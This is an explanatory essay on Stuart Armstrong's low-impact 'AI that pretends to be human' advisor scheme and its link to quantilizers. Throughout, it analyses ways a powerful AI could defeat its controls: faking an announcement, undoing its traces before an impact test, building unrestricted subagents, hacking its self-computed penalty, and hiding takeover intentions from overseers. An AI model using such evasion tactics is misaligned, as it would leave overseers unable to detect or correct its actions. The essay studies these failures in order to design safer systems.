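# Stuart Armstrong's "AI That Pretends to Be Human": Limiting an AI to Output a Human Could Plausibly Have Produced

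## The problem: a low-impact AI that can still be useful

"AI pretends to be human" is a proposal for getting useful advice from an AI too powerful to trust. The AI is designed to leave the world almost as it would have been without the AI, and it can send only a message that a human might plausibly have written. Its effect is measured only by comparing worlds where the advice worked, so good advice does not itself break the low-impact rule.

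Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this idea on 13 July 2015 in *The AI, the best human advisor*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much early writing on AI safety. His short follow-up on 8 September 2015, *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, replaces the simulated human with something simpler. The original post includes the heading "AI pretends to be human", and a LessWrong user called Houshalter gave a post nearly the same title, *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, on 2 February 2016. That post credits Armstrong with the idea but leaves out most of the technical setup around it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) restates the idea more formally in section 4.3. The paper is dated 2015 but did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until May 2017.

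### From a simple goal to a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein start from three ordinary instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would carry these out more or less as its owners meant, but a very powerful one has more options. It could seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips and then move on to other planets, end the spam by shutting down the internet, or eliminate the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The AI wouldn't have to be malicious to do any of this, because each outcome fits the instruction as worded.

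Asking an AI for a fixed amount doesn't help much. A commenter under *The AI, the best human advisor* suggested that an AI told to produce exactly ten million paperclips would have little reason to do anything drastic. The reply was that such an AI can never be certain it has succeeded, so it would make a few trillion to be safe and then keep counting them. The other obvious remedy is to forbid specific harms (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't make anyone less happy), but the list has to grow with the AI's power.

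Low impact is an attempt to do without the list. The term means that the AI leaves the world much as it would have been had the AI never run, whatever its goal happens to be. In Armstrong and Levinstein's notation the AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the goal, $R$ is the penalty function, which measures impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact weighs. They put an upper limit on $u$, choose it so that a score near the limit is fairly easy to reach, and put no limit on $R$. Without the cap, a large enough pile of paperclips could pay for any amount of damage.

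Armstrong's earlier post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013), gives a simple example. Let $u$ be 0 if the AI makes no paperclips and 1 if it makes at least one. Doing nothing scores 0 with no penalty. Making a paperclip or two scores close to 1 with a penalty close to 0. Taking over the universe to make sure of the paperclip scores slightly closer to 1 but incurs an enormous penalty, so the AI does better by just making a paperclip or two. Since it can always do nothing, a plan with a penalty $\mu R$ above 1 is never worth choosing.

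That last step assumes that doing nothing incurs little or no penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, disputed this in the comments on Armstrong's first post about reduced impact, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, about a year earlier. He argued that every act has butterfly effects, and that an AI facing a huge penalty for disturbing the world might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them out. In an example from the same exchange, an AI answers a question, the answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze averts a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then destroys Florida to cancel the effect of its answer.

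The defence is that $R$ compares forecasts, and a sneeze changes the weather without changing anyone's forecast of it. Armstrong and Levinstein make the same argument about an election so close that one capricious voter's breakfast decides it. Serving the voter apricots instead of biscuits is low impact, they argue, because nobody could have predicted the result. This defence works only if the AI can't trace the sneeze to the hurricane, and in the Florida example it can.

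### Would anyone be able to tell?

To compute $R$, the AI needs a definite picture of the world without it. Asking a running AI to imagine that it never existed risks problems, so Armstrong builds a chance that the AI never starts into the hardware. The signal that starts the AI travels down a wire and through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ ("not-X") the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Both are physical events whose consequences a good model of physics can predict. Low impact then means that the expected future given $X$ is close to the expected future given $\neg X$. The designers can make the blockage as rare as they like, because a probability conditional on $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ was.

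The hard part is measuring "close", and *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still lists the definition of low impact as an open problem. One candidate measure, coarse-graining, uses millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI for changing the probabilities of their values.

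The advisor scheme relies on a different measure, undetectability. Armstrong and Levinstein introduce it with a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives. If nobody today can tell from all the evidence whether this person existed, their impact was very low. The same test can be applied to an AI fifty years after it is switched on.

Take everything that one could record about the world at that later date, and imagine handing it to an ideal observer who also knows how things stood before the switch and has to decide between $X$ and $\neg X$. The observer is in effect a version of the AI with unlimited time and memory. (A human examiner won't do, since the AI might fool one, or leave none alive.) Given all of the data, such an observer might always get the answer right, however discreet the AI had been. So Armstrong and Levinstein feed in a random sample and ask how large it has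 to be before it tells strongly one way or the other:

$$\rho^* = \min\left\{\rho : \mathbb{E}'\left(\frac{P(g^{\rho}\mid X,b)}{P(g^{\rho}\mid \neg X,b)}\right) > 10 \ \text{ or } \ \mathbb{E}'\left(\frac{P(g^{\rho}\mid \neg X,b)}{P(g^{\rho}\mid X,b)}\right) > 10\right\}$$

Here $g^{\rho}$ is a random sample containing a fraction $\rho$ of the data, $b$ is the background knowledge from before the switch, and $P$ is the ideal observer's probability. The AI cannot run the ideal observer, so it has to estimate now what the observer would conclude, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is that estimate. For an observer who starts at even odds, a ratio above 10 means the odds have passed 10 to 1.

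If an AI has covered the planet in paperclip factories, an observer can detect it from a tiny fraction $\rho^*$ of the data. If it made three paperclips and stopped, the observer needs nearly all the data. The paper sets the penalty $R$ equal to $\rho^*$, which is backwards because $\rho^*$ grows as the AI gets harder to detect. A penalty like $1/\rho^* - 1$ would work, since it is zero when the observer needs all the data and grows without limit as $\rho^*$ approaches zero.

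The most natural way for the AI to cheat the fifty-year test is to cover up what it did. Armstrong first worked out the test in *Reduced impact AI* (November 2013), where a commenter pointed out that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. Replies listed what it would have to fake or undo, including the art and engineering that people would have produced in the meantime, the memories of whole societies, and the light that had already left for other stars. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the AI might plant a small bias that shows only after year fifty. Examining a period of time instead of a single moment helps with that, but the bias could still show only after the period ends.

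The AI has to run in a sealed room that hides whether it ever ran. Otherwise, differences between the $X$ worlds and the $\neg X$ worlds could come from people knowing the AI was there, and not just from its decisions. In the 2013 version, the operators also overwrite the AI's mind after an hour and shake the room vigorously. A "box" in AI safety is usually meant to confine the AI, but Armstrong assumes that this AI has tools and could get out if it chose, and he relies on the penalty to make getting out a bad choice.

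### Leaving no trace, doing no work

Armstrong headed one part of *Reduced impact AI* "A very complicated way of doing nothing", which fairly describes the design so far. An AI that must make the world indistinguishable from one in which it never ran can succeed by doing nothing. Giving it a worthwhile goal changes little, because achieving that goal would have detectable effects. If a comet were approaching and the AI told people where to aim a laser to stop it, a planet that would have become uninhabitable would instead be full of people. Even one correct answer to a small question would lead people to build more AIs and write philosophy papers about them.

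Armstrong and Levinstein don't trust trial and error to find a safe value of $\mu$. The procedure would start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, lower it in small steps, and stop at the first sign of useful work. But nobody knows the right value or step size. Even after a million harmless steps, the next one may skip the useful range and reach a value at which $u$ dominates and the AI is dangerous. For some tasks there may be no useful range, if any visible action has large and predictable consequences.

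Present-day systems show a mild form of the same trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), penalising language-model agents for granting favours that harmed an absent team cut the harm rate among the test's "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful, lowering the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also subtract a weighted penalty from the goal, but they adjust the weight over time, raising it after each observed failure. This is sensible for an agent that edits code, but it doesn't help if nobody survives the first failure.

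### Two earlier loopholes

Armstrong kept the penalty strict but made one specific exception to it. His index of posts, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, lists the advisor scheme under "High impact from low impact, best advice", and two other designs came before it.

The 2013 design in *Reduced impact AI* exempts an output channel from the penalty. Suppose the AI sends a message $O$, the coordinates for the laser. The penalty now compares the future given $X$ and $O$ with the future given $\neg X$ and the same $O$, so the consequences of the message appear on both sides and cancel. This requires that the message be possible with the AI off. So if the starting signal fails, the output wire connects to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message. The gas is extremely unlikely to produce the right coordinates, but conditioning on $O$ only requires a nonzero probability. Daniel Dewey,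 another AI safety researcher, pointed out that anyone who saw a coherent message and knew the signal had failed would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on. Armstrong fixed this by specifying in the comparison that the gas produced the message.

The AI can then affect the world only through $O$. This is an improvement, but $O$ itself is as dangerous as ever. The AI's impact penalty ignores the effects of the message, so a manipulative message is penalized no more than an honest one. Armstrong knew this and relied on restricting the message to coordinates. That may be enough when the laser is already on the moon. A commenter asked what happens when the question is how to build the laser in twelve months, where any range of answers wide enough to be useful may be too wide to be safe. By April 2015 Armstrong was writing that the exempt channel "feels like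 cheating".

The post with that remark, *High impact from low impact*, does not use an exemption. In its example, an asteroid is coming, and aiming the laser takes an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. Two AIs, which the later paper calls Alice and Bob, supply one each. Alice's goal and penalty cover only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the y-coordinate is wrong and the laser misses whatever Alice does, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact, and Alice gives it. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. Both are actually on, so the laser hits. This works without deceiving either AI. Alice may be almost certain that Bob is running, but the design gives worlds with Bob in them no weight in Alice's choice. The penalty also applies to the message, so hiding something dangerous in the coordinates would count against Alice.

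Problems arise when the AIs can see each other. If they control robots that move around, each will meet the other and see that it is on, while its own motivation requires it to act as though the other were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect complicated explanations at that point and regard the resulting behaviour as undefined. Even a stationary Alice could build a helper machine that behaves well if Bob is off and does anything if Bob is on, because the penalty covers only the first case.

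Commenters on *High impact from low impact* found another flaw. Alice plans for a world that the asteroid is about to hit, so she ignores any harm that would come after the impact. Their example was a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware, sold only to people who would not want their money back before the asteroid hit. When Armstrong announced the paper in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether a coordinate is as safe as it looks. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" number might affect the world in a way nobody intended. If an exact model of the laser and the asteroid were already available, a system that only solves mathematical problems would be enough.

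Armstrong attempted a repair on 6 July 2015 in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, where the two AIs design the motivation of a robot that goes out and aims the laser. The robot's idea of low impact then has to carry over from worlds where the other AI is off to worlds where it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on. The rule is perfectly low impact when judged only by the worlds where the other AI is off, and they had no easy way to exclude such rules. One week after the attempted repair, Armstrong posted the advisor scheme, which goes back to a single AI and has a human or a simulated human in the box write the message whenever the AI is off. This scheme moves the loophole from the message to the success of the advice.

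## How the scheme works: a stand-in author and a test of success

The sealed room hides whether the AI ran, but a page of sound investment advice coming out of it reveals that it did. Under a strict undetectability penalty, the AI would therefore send nothing. The 2013 design avoided this by exempting the message from the penalty, which made the message the dangerous part. In *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong applies the penalty to the message and changes what happens when the AI is off.

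### Three steps to useful advice

The first step is to put a second possible author, the stand-in author, in the box. Armstrong's preferred choice is a whole brain emulation (WBE), a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person would. If the AI sends no message, the emulation writes one. A coherent message arrives either way, so its arrival doesn't show that the AI ran. If no emulation is available, Armstrong suggests a human volunteer willing to die or take amnesia pills at the end of the experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest someone who is about to die anyway, or who has sworn eternal silence. These conditions are there so that the volunteer can't later reveal that the AI wrote the message.

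With a stand-in author in place, the AI can speak, but the penalty pushes it towards perfect imitation. Advice better than the emulation's own would be a clue that the AI wrote it, so the safest course is to write what the emulation would have written, mistakes included. In the post's version, the emulation also writes if the AI is on but silent, so staying silent would be equally safe. Either way, the owners of a very powerful AI get only one person's ordinary advice.

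Armstrong's example shows how ordinary. The owners want advice that will make them ten million dollars within a year. The emulation runs fast and gets three subjective weeks, meaning three weeks as it experiences them, to come up with something. Armstrong assumes that its advice has a 0.1% chance of working, while the AI could give advice that almost certainly works. Let $A$ stand for success. Then

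$$\frac{P(A\mid X)}{P(A\mid \neg X)} \approx \frac{1}{0.001} = 1000$$

Learning that the owners got rich multiplies an observer's odds that the AI ran by about 1,000, far above the undetectability test's threshold of 10. To avoid the penalty, the AI would have to keep its success rate close to the emulation's.

The last step removes this problem by measuring impact only among worlds where the advice worked. The imagined observer starts out knowing that the owners got rich and has to judge from everything else whether the AI ran. If $g$ is everything else, the total evidence splits into two factors:

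$$\frac{P(g,A\mid X)}{P(g,A\mid \neg X)} = \frac{P(A\mid X)}{P(A\mid \neg X)} \times \frac{P(g\mid A,X)}{P(g\mid A,\neg X)}$$

The first factor on the right is the 1,000 that comes from success itself, and conditioning on success removes it. The second factor, which stays in the penalty, compares a world where the AI made the owners rich with one where the emulation got lucky. If the AI's message also contained code that released self-replicating machines, this factor would be enormous, because an emulation that happens to pick the right investments almost never writes such code as well. The wording of the message also counts as evidence, so the message has to be one that the emulation might have written. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it greatly raises the probability of an outcome that the owners might have reached anyway.

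This penalty doesn't cover the worlds where the advice fails. Suppose a message has a 99% chance of making the owners rich and a 1% chance of starting a war that kills them. The comparison leaves out the war, so the AI would treat it as no worse than any other failure to make them rich. A natural fix is to add a second comparison, among the worlds where the advice fails.

### Why the owners announce their success

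The AI needs a definition of success that it can apply. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the owners wait a year, and if they have multiplied their fortune by, say, ten, they announce "the AI's advice was good". $A$ now stands for this announcement. The penalty conditions on the announcement rather than on wealth because an announcement is easier to define.

Making the same announcement the AI's goal would be very dangerous. An AI told to ensure $A$ could forge the announcement or coerce the people who make it, without making anybody rich. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same problem for AIs that learn from a reward signal. An agent that understands the world well enough can see that tampering with the signal would earn it more reward than doing the task. Since people would shut it down if they caught it, it has a reason to hide its intentions until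 it has a workable plan for taking over.

The scheme evaluates the condition $A$ in the worlds where the AI is off. No superintelligence is trying to fake the announcement there, so it is a reasonable sign that the owners really got rich. The AI has to match those worlds, and a forged announcement by owners who are still poor would stand out.

The argument depends on false announcements being much rarer than lucky successes. If the emulation's advice works 0.1% of the time, and the owners also announce success by mistake 0.1% of the time, then about half of the comparison worlds contain an announcement but no fortune, and a forged announcement would fit in quite well among them.

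### Replacing the emulation

Two months later, Armstrong's follow-up dropped the emulation, whose only role had been to ensure that another author could credibly have produced the AI's message. If the message is short, a chatbot with access to a huge collection of human responses could fill that role. For financial advice, the designers could require a specialised vocabulary or train the chatbot on financial news. The AI then acts as the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human advisor.

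Using a chatbot as the stand-in author means that nobody has to wait for brain emulation, and Armstrong expected it to make the odds easier to calculate precisely. But a chatbot of 2015 had no judgement, whereas the designers can tell an emulation not to suggest anything crazy, and a sensible person will mostly comply. A present-day language model would write much better advice, but the more capable the stand-in is, the more the owners have to worry about whether they can trust it too.

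Some questions don't need an author. Suppose the owners have a list of 1,000 stocks and want to know which will rise the most over the coming year. When the AI is off, an algorithm picks one at random. Only one stock will come top (ignoring ties), so the base rate of success, the chance that the stand-in's advice works without the AI, is exactly 1/1000. This holds whatever anyone believes about the market, as long as the owners' own purchases don't affect which stock wins. The message also carries only about ten bits of information, too few to hide code in. The drawback is that somebody has to list the possible answers in advance, so the AI can only choose among plans, not devise a new one.

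In Armstrong's last variant, internet users submit answers. The AI picks the best one, or, if the AI is off, the box outputs one at random. Ryan Carey, commenting on the follow-up, thought that multiple choice with human-suggested options was the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour. The answers can now contain ideas the designers never thought of, but the AI can do no better than the best submission. The owners also no longer know the exact base rate. If 3 submissions out of 1,000 would work, the rate is 0.3%, but the owners don't know that there are 3. Anyone can submit an answer, including people who want to do harm.

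### Is a human author safe?

A commenter under *The AI, the best human advisor* asked why anyone should consider the emulation safe. The commenter argued that natural intelligence is no friendlier by design than a naively built AI, and that a human with the same power might destroy just as much. The reply was that the human's power is limited, so an emulation is unlikely to be able to write a single message that starts a process that takes over the universe, whatever its motives.

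That depends on how long the emulation has to think. Another commenter linked to a story by Yudkowsky in which ordinary minds with enough time outwit the slower beings who run them. Armstrong replied that this was why the emulation gets only three subjective weeks. The post also justifies the limit on the grounds that an emulation may drift in strange directions under more extreme conditions.

Commenters under *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* argued about an AI imitating a human with bad intentions, such as Hitler. Houshalter answered that the designers could choose a good person, or themselves, and that even Hitler couldn't hack a human brain or invent a superintelligent AI. Houshalter compared questioning an AI that imitates Hitler to writing him a letter and reading the reply. The objector replied that killing everybody doesn't take superintelligence, and that a skilled demagogue could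 start a world war without leaving the box.

Houshalter is right that a demagogue can do far less with a single letter than with a political career, but the designers still have to choose the stand-in author carefully. The AI's impact is low only compared with that author's. If the author is malicious, the AI has no incentive to leave the malice out, and a limit on thinking time doesn't change that.

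Houshalter also argued that an AI imitating a human wouldn't ask to leave its box, because the human it imitates isn't in one. Armstrong can't use this argument, because his emulation is in the box. A confined person might plead for release, so a plea wouldn't look out of place in a message from the AI. Conditioning on success filters out messages that contain only a plea, since they don't make anyone rich, but good advice with a plea attached would pass.

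### Why not just ask for less?

Several commenters thought that a modest goal or a smaller computer would achieve the same result as this complicated scheme. Armstrong had already considered modest goals in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (October 2011). A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level. Armstrong's satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips, so it meets its target once it assigns a 90% probability to having made ten.

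However, a satisficer can reach its target by becoming a maximiser or building one. A maximiser of the same score does at least as well as a satisficer, and rewriting a few lines of code may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. In a reader's example that Armstrong added to the post, the satisficer has to make the switch. Sally, who has a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 to get 10, so her expected total is exactly 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

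Other commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. It also has no reason not to, and a design that is indifferent between a harmless plan and a catastrophic one isn't safe. One commenter proposed building the cutoff into the score, so that extra paperclips are worth nothing. But that AI is still a maximiser, with a capped score, and it over-insures just like the AI told to make exactly ten million. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) Armstrong wrote that a satisficer was the obvious route to reduced impact but had "proved unlikely to work". He tried again in 2015 and later wrote in his index of posts that he had "big doubts" about the attempt.

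Another problem with limiting computing power is that nobody knows how much ability a given amount of computing produces. Houshalter had proposed such a limit before writing the 2016 post, but begins the post by conceding that a superintelligent AI might still lie and manipulate with little computing power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers agents that optimise less strongly for their target, but doesn't expect the gain in safety to justify the loss of ability, because the restriction weakens all of the agent's planning and execution. Armstrong's scheme restricts only what the AI can send, so the AI can use its full ability to search for the best message that a human might have written.

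Armstrong's main objection to computing limits was that an AI can obey them and still get round them by building another AI. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015), he considers an AI that must achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles. It could spend those cycles creating a subagent, a second agent with the same goal and no limit. Caps on energy fail in the same way, and so does a rule against leaving a particular space, which he discusses in *Tackling the subagent problem* (January 2016). The designers can't just ban subagents, because nobody can define them exactly, and the AI could build something that an imperfect definition doesn't cover. Armstrong's borderline cases include a corporation, an employee, an idea that spreads through the population, and a pile of rocks with water running through it that happens to work as a slow computer.

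The commenter who wanted a computing limit replied that the AI is in a box, where its owners can measure everything it uses, and that if it can get out they have already failed. But Armstrong relies on the penalty, not the box, to contain the AI. Requiring undetectability restricts subagents without having to define them, since a powerful subagent would leave traces that count against the AI that built it. Armstrong thought this was probably the most promising approach to subagents, though he worried that if the definition of undetectability had a loophole, the subagents would still exist and could exploit it. Some later penalties measure what an agent can do instead of the traces it leaves, and *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (February 2020) shows that an agent can often weaken these penalties by building a subagent.

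### Disagreements about the odds

The 0.1% in the investment example is an assumption. The owners, the AI and the far better informed future observer might each estimate the emulation's chances differently, and the AI can only guess at the observer's estimate. *The AI, the best human advisor* says the scheme should work if all three agree on how likely the owners are to get rich with the emulation's advice and without it. If they disagree, "there might be problems", and Armstrong left the question for later.

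The scheme could go wrong if the owners believe in the 0.1% but the observer knows this particular person well enough to put the chance at one in a billion. Then, in most of the worlds where the owners get rich without the AI, something bizarre has happened. The AI only has to resemble those worlds, so it can do bizarre things too. Armstrong wants a minimum base rate for a similar reason, but that minimum is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. The list of 1,000 stocks largely avoids the problem because everyone can agree on 1/1000.

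Even with agreed odds, the goal may be too big. Armstrong warns that the greater the goal's impact, the more the AI can hide its own influence within it. This matters little for a goal of ten million dollars, since one more rich household barely changes the world. One commenter noted that Robin Parbrook, whom they described as the best-performing long-term fund manager, was almost unknown. But if the owners ask for control of a national economy, every world in which they succeed is very different from today's, and an observer would have trouble telling which differences came from the AI. The same problem affects some of the most attractive uses, such as another commenter's suggestion of asking for a better approach to building friendly AI, because a correct answer would change almost everything.

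### A penalty that the AI computes for itself

Armstrong and Levinstein raise a problem that would affect any version of the scheme. The AI computes the penalty $R$ using its own probability estimates, so if it can rewrite its own code, it might change how it makes those estimates so that $R$ comes out low whatever it does. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions share the commitment. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this "fully reassuring", because a small mistake in the definition could be disastrous. For example, the AI can alter the hardware if the designers define the estimate as the output of a particular piece of hardware, or alter the code that prepares the estimate's inputs if they define the estimate properly but forget that code. More generally, Armstrong and Levinstein expect an agent to try to change any goal that, like $R$, isn't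 a utility function (a fixed score for outcomes).

Armstrong's later work makes one part of this less worrying. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (July 2020) argues that an agent with an impact penalty has a reason to restrict its own future actions if the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve by acting optimally. If the penalty only compares the world with a baseline fixed in advance, the agent is "kinda" consistent, though it can sometimes get the same effect as restricting itself by moving into a position where certain actions no longer work. Undetectability looks closer to the fixed-baseline case, since the world without the AI doesn't depend on anything the AI does.

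A commenter on that post added that a penalty calculated outside the agent can ignore any restrictions the agent has placed on itself, but an agent that calculates its own penalty could probably find a way to hack it. The advisor AI calculates its own penalty, though it is supposed to send one message and then switch itself off. That leaves it less time to tamper with the calculation, but a fast AI may not need much.

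## How much risk gets through: the link to quantilizers

A person who writes investment advice will occasionally write something harmful, and the stated goal may ignore that harm, for example when other people lose money. Armstrong's AI sends messages that the human it pretends to be might have written, so it can send harmful ones too. We can work out how much more often it would do so than the human would by comparing it with a design called a quantilizer.

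Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction $q$. The trusted distribution might be the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. With $q = 0.1$, the agent picks from the best tenth of what the human might have done.

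Let $H(m)$ be the probability that the trusted human would write message $m$. The best fraction has total probability $q$ under $H$, and the quantilizer spreads a total probability of 1 over it. Each message there becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before (one on the boundary may gain less), and every other message gets zero. So the quantilizer's probability $Q(m)$ is never more than $H(m)/q$. If the hidden cost $c(m)$ is never negative, then

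$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_m Q(m)\,c(m) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_m H(m)\,c(m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_H[c]}{q}$$

The expected hidden cost is at most 10 times the human's at $q = 0.1$ and at most 100 times at $q = 0.01$, even if nobody knows what the hidden cost consists of. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cap does better on the goal, because the quantilizer gives the best messages as much probability as the cap allows.

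Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer will rarely hand its task over to a maximiser if the human would almost never do so.

### The base rate sets the quantile

Suppose that every message either certainly works or certainly fails. The base rate $p$ is then the total probability, under $H$, of the messages that work. In worlds where the AI is off and the owners got rich, each working message was the one sent with probability $H(m)/p$. To be perfectly undetectable, the AI has to match those probabilities, and since it also wants to succeed, it sends nothing that fails. Its probability of sending $m$ is therefore

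$$S(m) = \begin{cases} H(m)/p & \text{if } m \text{ works} \\ 0 & \text{if } m \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

This is a quantilizer with $q = p$. Ranking the messages by success puts the ones that work at the top, and these make up a fraction $p$ of what the human would write.

So the AI is at most $1/p$ times as likely as the human to send any message. Suppose one human message in a million is disastrous, and all the disastrous ones make money. At $p = 1/1000$, the AI sends a disastrous message once in a thousand uses.

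This helps to settle an objection in the comments on *The AI, the best human advisor*. The commenter accepted that the best human advice wouldn't destroy the universe, but thought it might well cause a market crash or a civil war while positioning the owners to profit. The commenter described the 0.1% base rate as a tunable parameter that trades effectiveness against risk. (Taylor's abstract has almost the same example, a maximiser that wins money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.)

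The commenter was right. The penalty doesn't help here, because the comparison worlds contain the same crashes. The risk depends on the share of successful human advice that works by causing harm. If one emulation in a thousand makes its owners rich, and a tenth of those do it by crashing the market, the AI crashes the market in a tenth of its uses, compared with one in 10,000 for the emulation alone.

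The owners can reduce this risk by instructing the emulation not to profit from disasters, to the extent that it obeys, or by asking for less money. If they ask for a sum that the emulation could earn one time in three, the AI at most triples the risk. They can't choose $q$ separately from the goal, and no choice of $q$ makes a goal safe if people can only reach it by doing harm. For ordinary quantilizers, a large $q$ includes too much mediocre advice, while a small $q$ may leave only harmful advice.

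### When advice might not work

Real advice is rarely certain to work, so the match with a quantilizer fails. Let $s(m)$ be the chance that message $m$ works, and $p_S$ the AI's overall success rate. Among successes, message $m$ has probability $H(m)s(m)/p$ with the AI off and $S(m)s(m)/p_S$ with it on. Setting these equal cancels $s(m)$ and leaves $S$ proportional to $H$. So an AI that must leave no evidence has to imitate the human, except that it can drop messages with no chance of working.

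Any further gain requires a penalty that allows some deviation from the human's behavior. Suppose the human is equally likely to write either of two messages, one that works 20% of the time and one that works 80%. If the AI matches the human exactly, it has the same 50% success rate. If it always sends the better message, it succeeds 80% of the time. The better message accounts for 80% of the human's successes, so seeing it after a success multiplies the odds that the AI was on by only $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The undetectability test allows odds of up to 10.

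But the same tolerance lets through more risk. If the odds on each message can reach 10, the AI can be up to $10/p$ times as likely as the human to send it, and the one-in-a-million disaster could become one in a hundred. Armstrong and Levinstein's test may be looser still, because it averages the odds instead of capping them for each message. If the average runs over the messages that the AI would send, the AI could send disastrous ones almost 10% of the time and still pass. The AI has no reason to prefer disastrous messages unless they are more reliable, but the test wouldn't stop it from sending them. A separate cap for each message would be safer.

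Armstrong's original post uses another limit, allowing only messages that the emulation would send with a probability of at least 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If the human succeeds 1 time in 1,000, a working message at this floor accounts for a tenth of those successes, so the AI could send it every time and produce odds of exactly 10. The floor would exclude a particular message that the human sends once in a million, which a quantilizer would only keep rare. It would not limit how often the AI sends a harmful message just above the floor.

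The floor can't apply to whole texts. If each word of a 100-word message had a probability of 1/10 given the words before it, the message would have a probability of $10^{-100}$, and no useful paragraph would pass. The floor could apply to short answers, such as the name of a company, or to kinds of message, such as "buy shares in this company" in any wording. If it applied to kinds of message, the AI would still choose the wording, which could carry something hidden. It would be safer for the AI to pick the kind of message and for the stand-in author to write the text.

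The strength of the selection can also be measured in bits. If we draw 1,000 messages from the human distribution, the best will typically be around the top thousandth, and pointing to it takes about ten bits, or $\log_2(1/q)$ in general. A quantilizer therefore achieves its goal about as well as an optimiser whose output is limited to roughly that many bits. I don't think this shows that, for safety, quantilizing is just a complicated way of limiting output, because the risk also depends on what the bits select from. Using ten bits to pick one of a thousand human messages doesn't carry the same risk as having a machine execute ten bits as a command.

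### When is quantilizing the best choice?

The $1/q$ guarantee assumes that a message can be worse than it looks but not better. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. It divides an agent's performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. The human demonstrations can lose at most a fixed amount of implicit reward on average.

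If implicit reward has an upper limit but no lower one, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitating the human or optimising the explicit reward has a better guarantee. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee. To see why, suppose half of a person's messages do hidden good worth 100 and half do hidden harm worth 100, so the average is zero. If only the harmful half make money, a quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ loses 100 every time, and the argument also works with a million in place of 100.

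An upper limit seems reasonable for investment tips, since few of them do enormous hidden good. The limit is less obviously reasonable for a request such as a plan for medical research.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one:

- In Mountain Car, the true aim was to get a car out of a valley quickly, while the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The human data were 901 attempts.
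- In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, while the proxy rewarded leaning forward. There were 3,835 attempts.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. There were 380 attempts.

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the attempts that scored best on the proxy. They beat the pure optimiser in all three tasks, because it gamed the proxy each time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than the plain imitator, but those with larger $q$ didn't. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

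I wouldn't conclude much from the failures, because the best 1% of 380 attempts is about four, which is very little to learn from. The results are decent evidence that quantilizing is better than optimising a bad proxy, but weak evidence that it's better than copying people.

### Using the advisor more than once

If each use carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent uses is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

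The risk is greater if the harm depends on several messages together. If each message can be 1,000 times as likely as under the human distribution, a particular sequence of five can be $1000^5 = 10^{15}$ times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to quantilize once over the whole policy, the complete plan for how to act in every situation, so that the factor of $1/q$ applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

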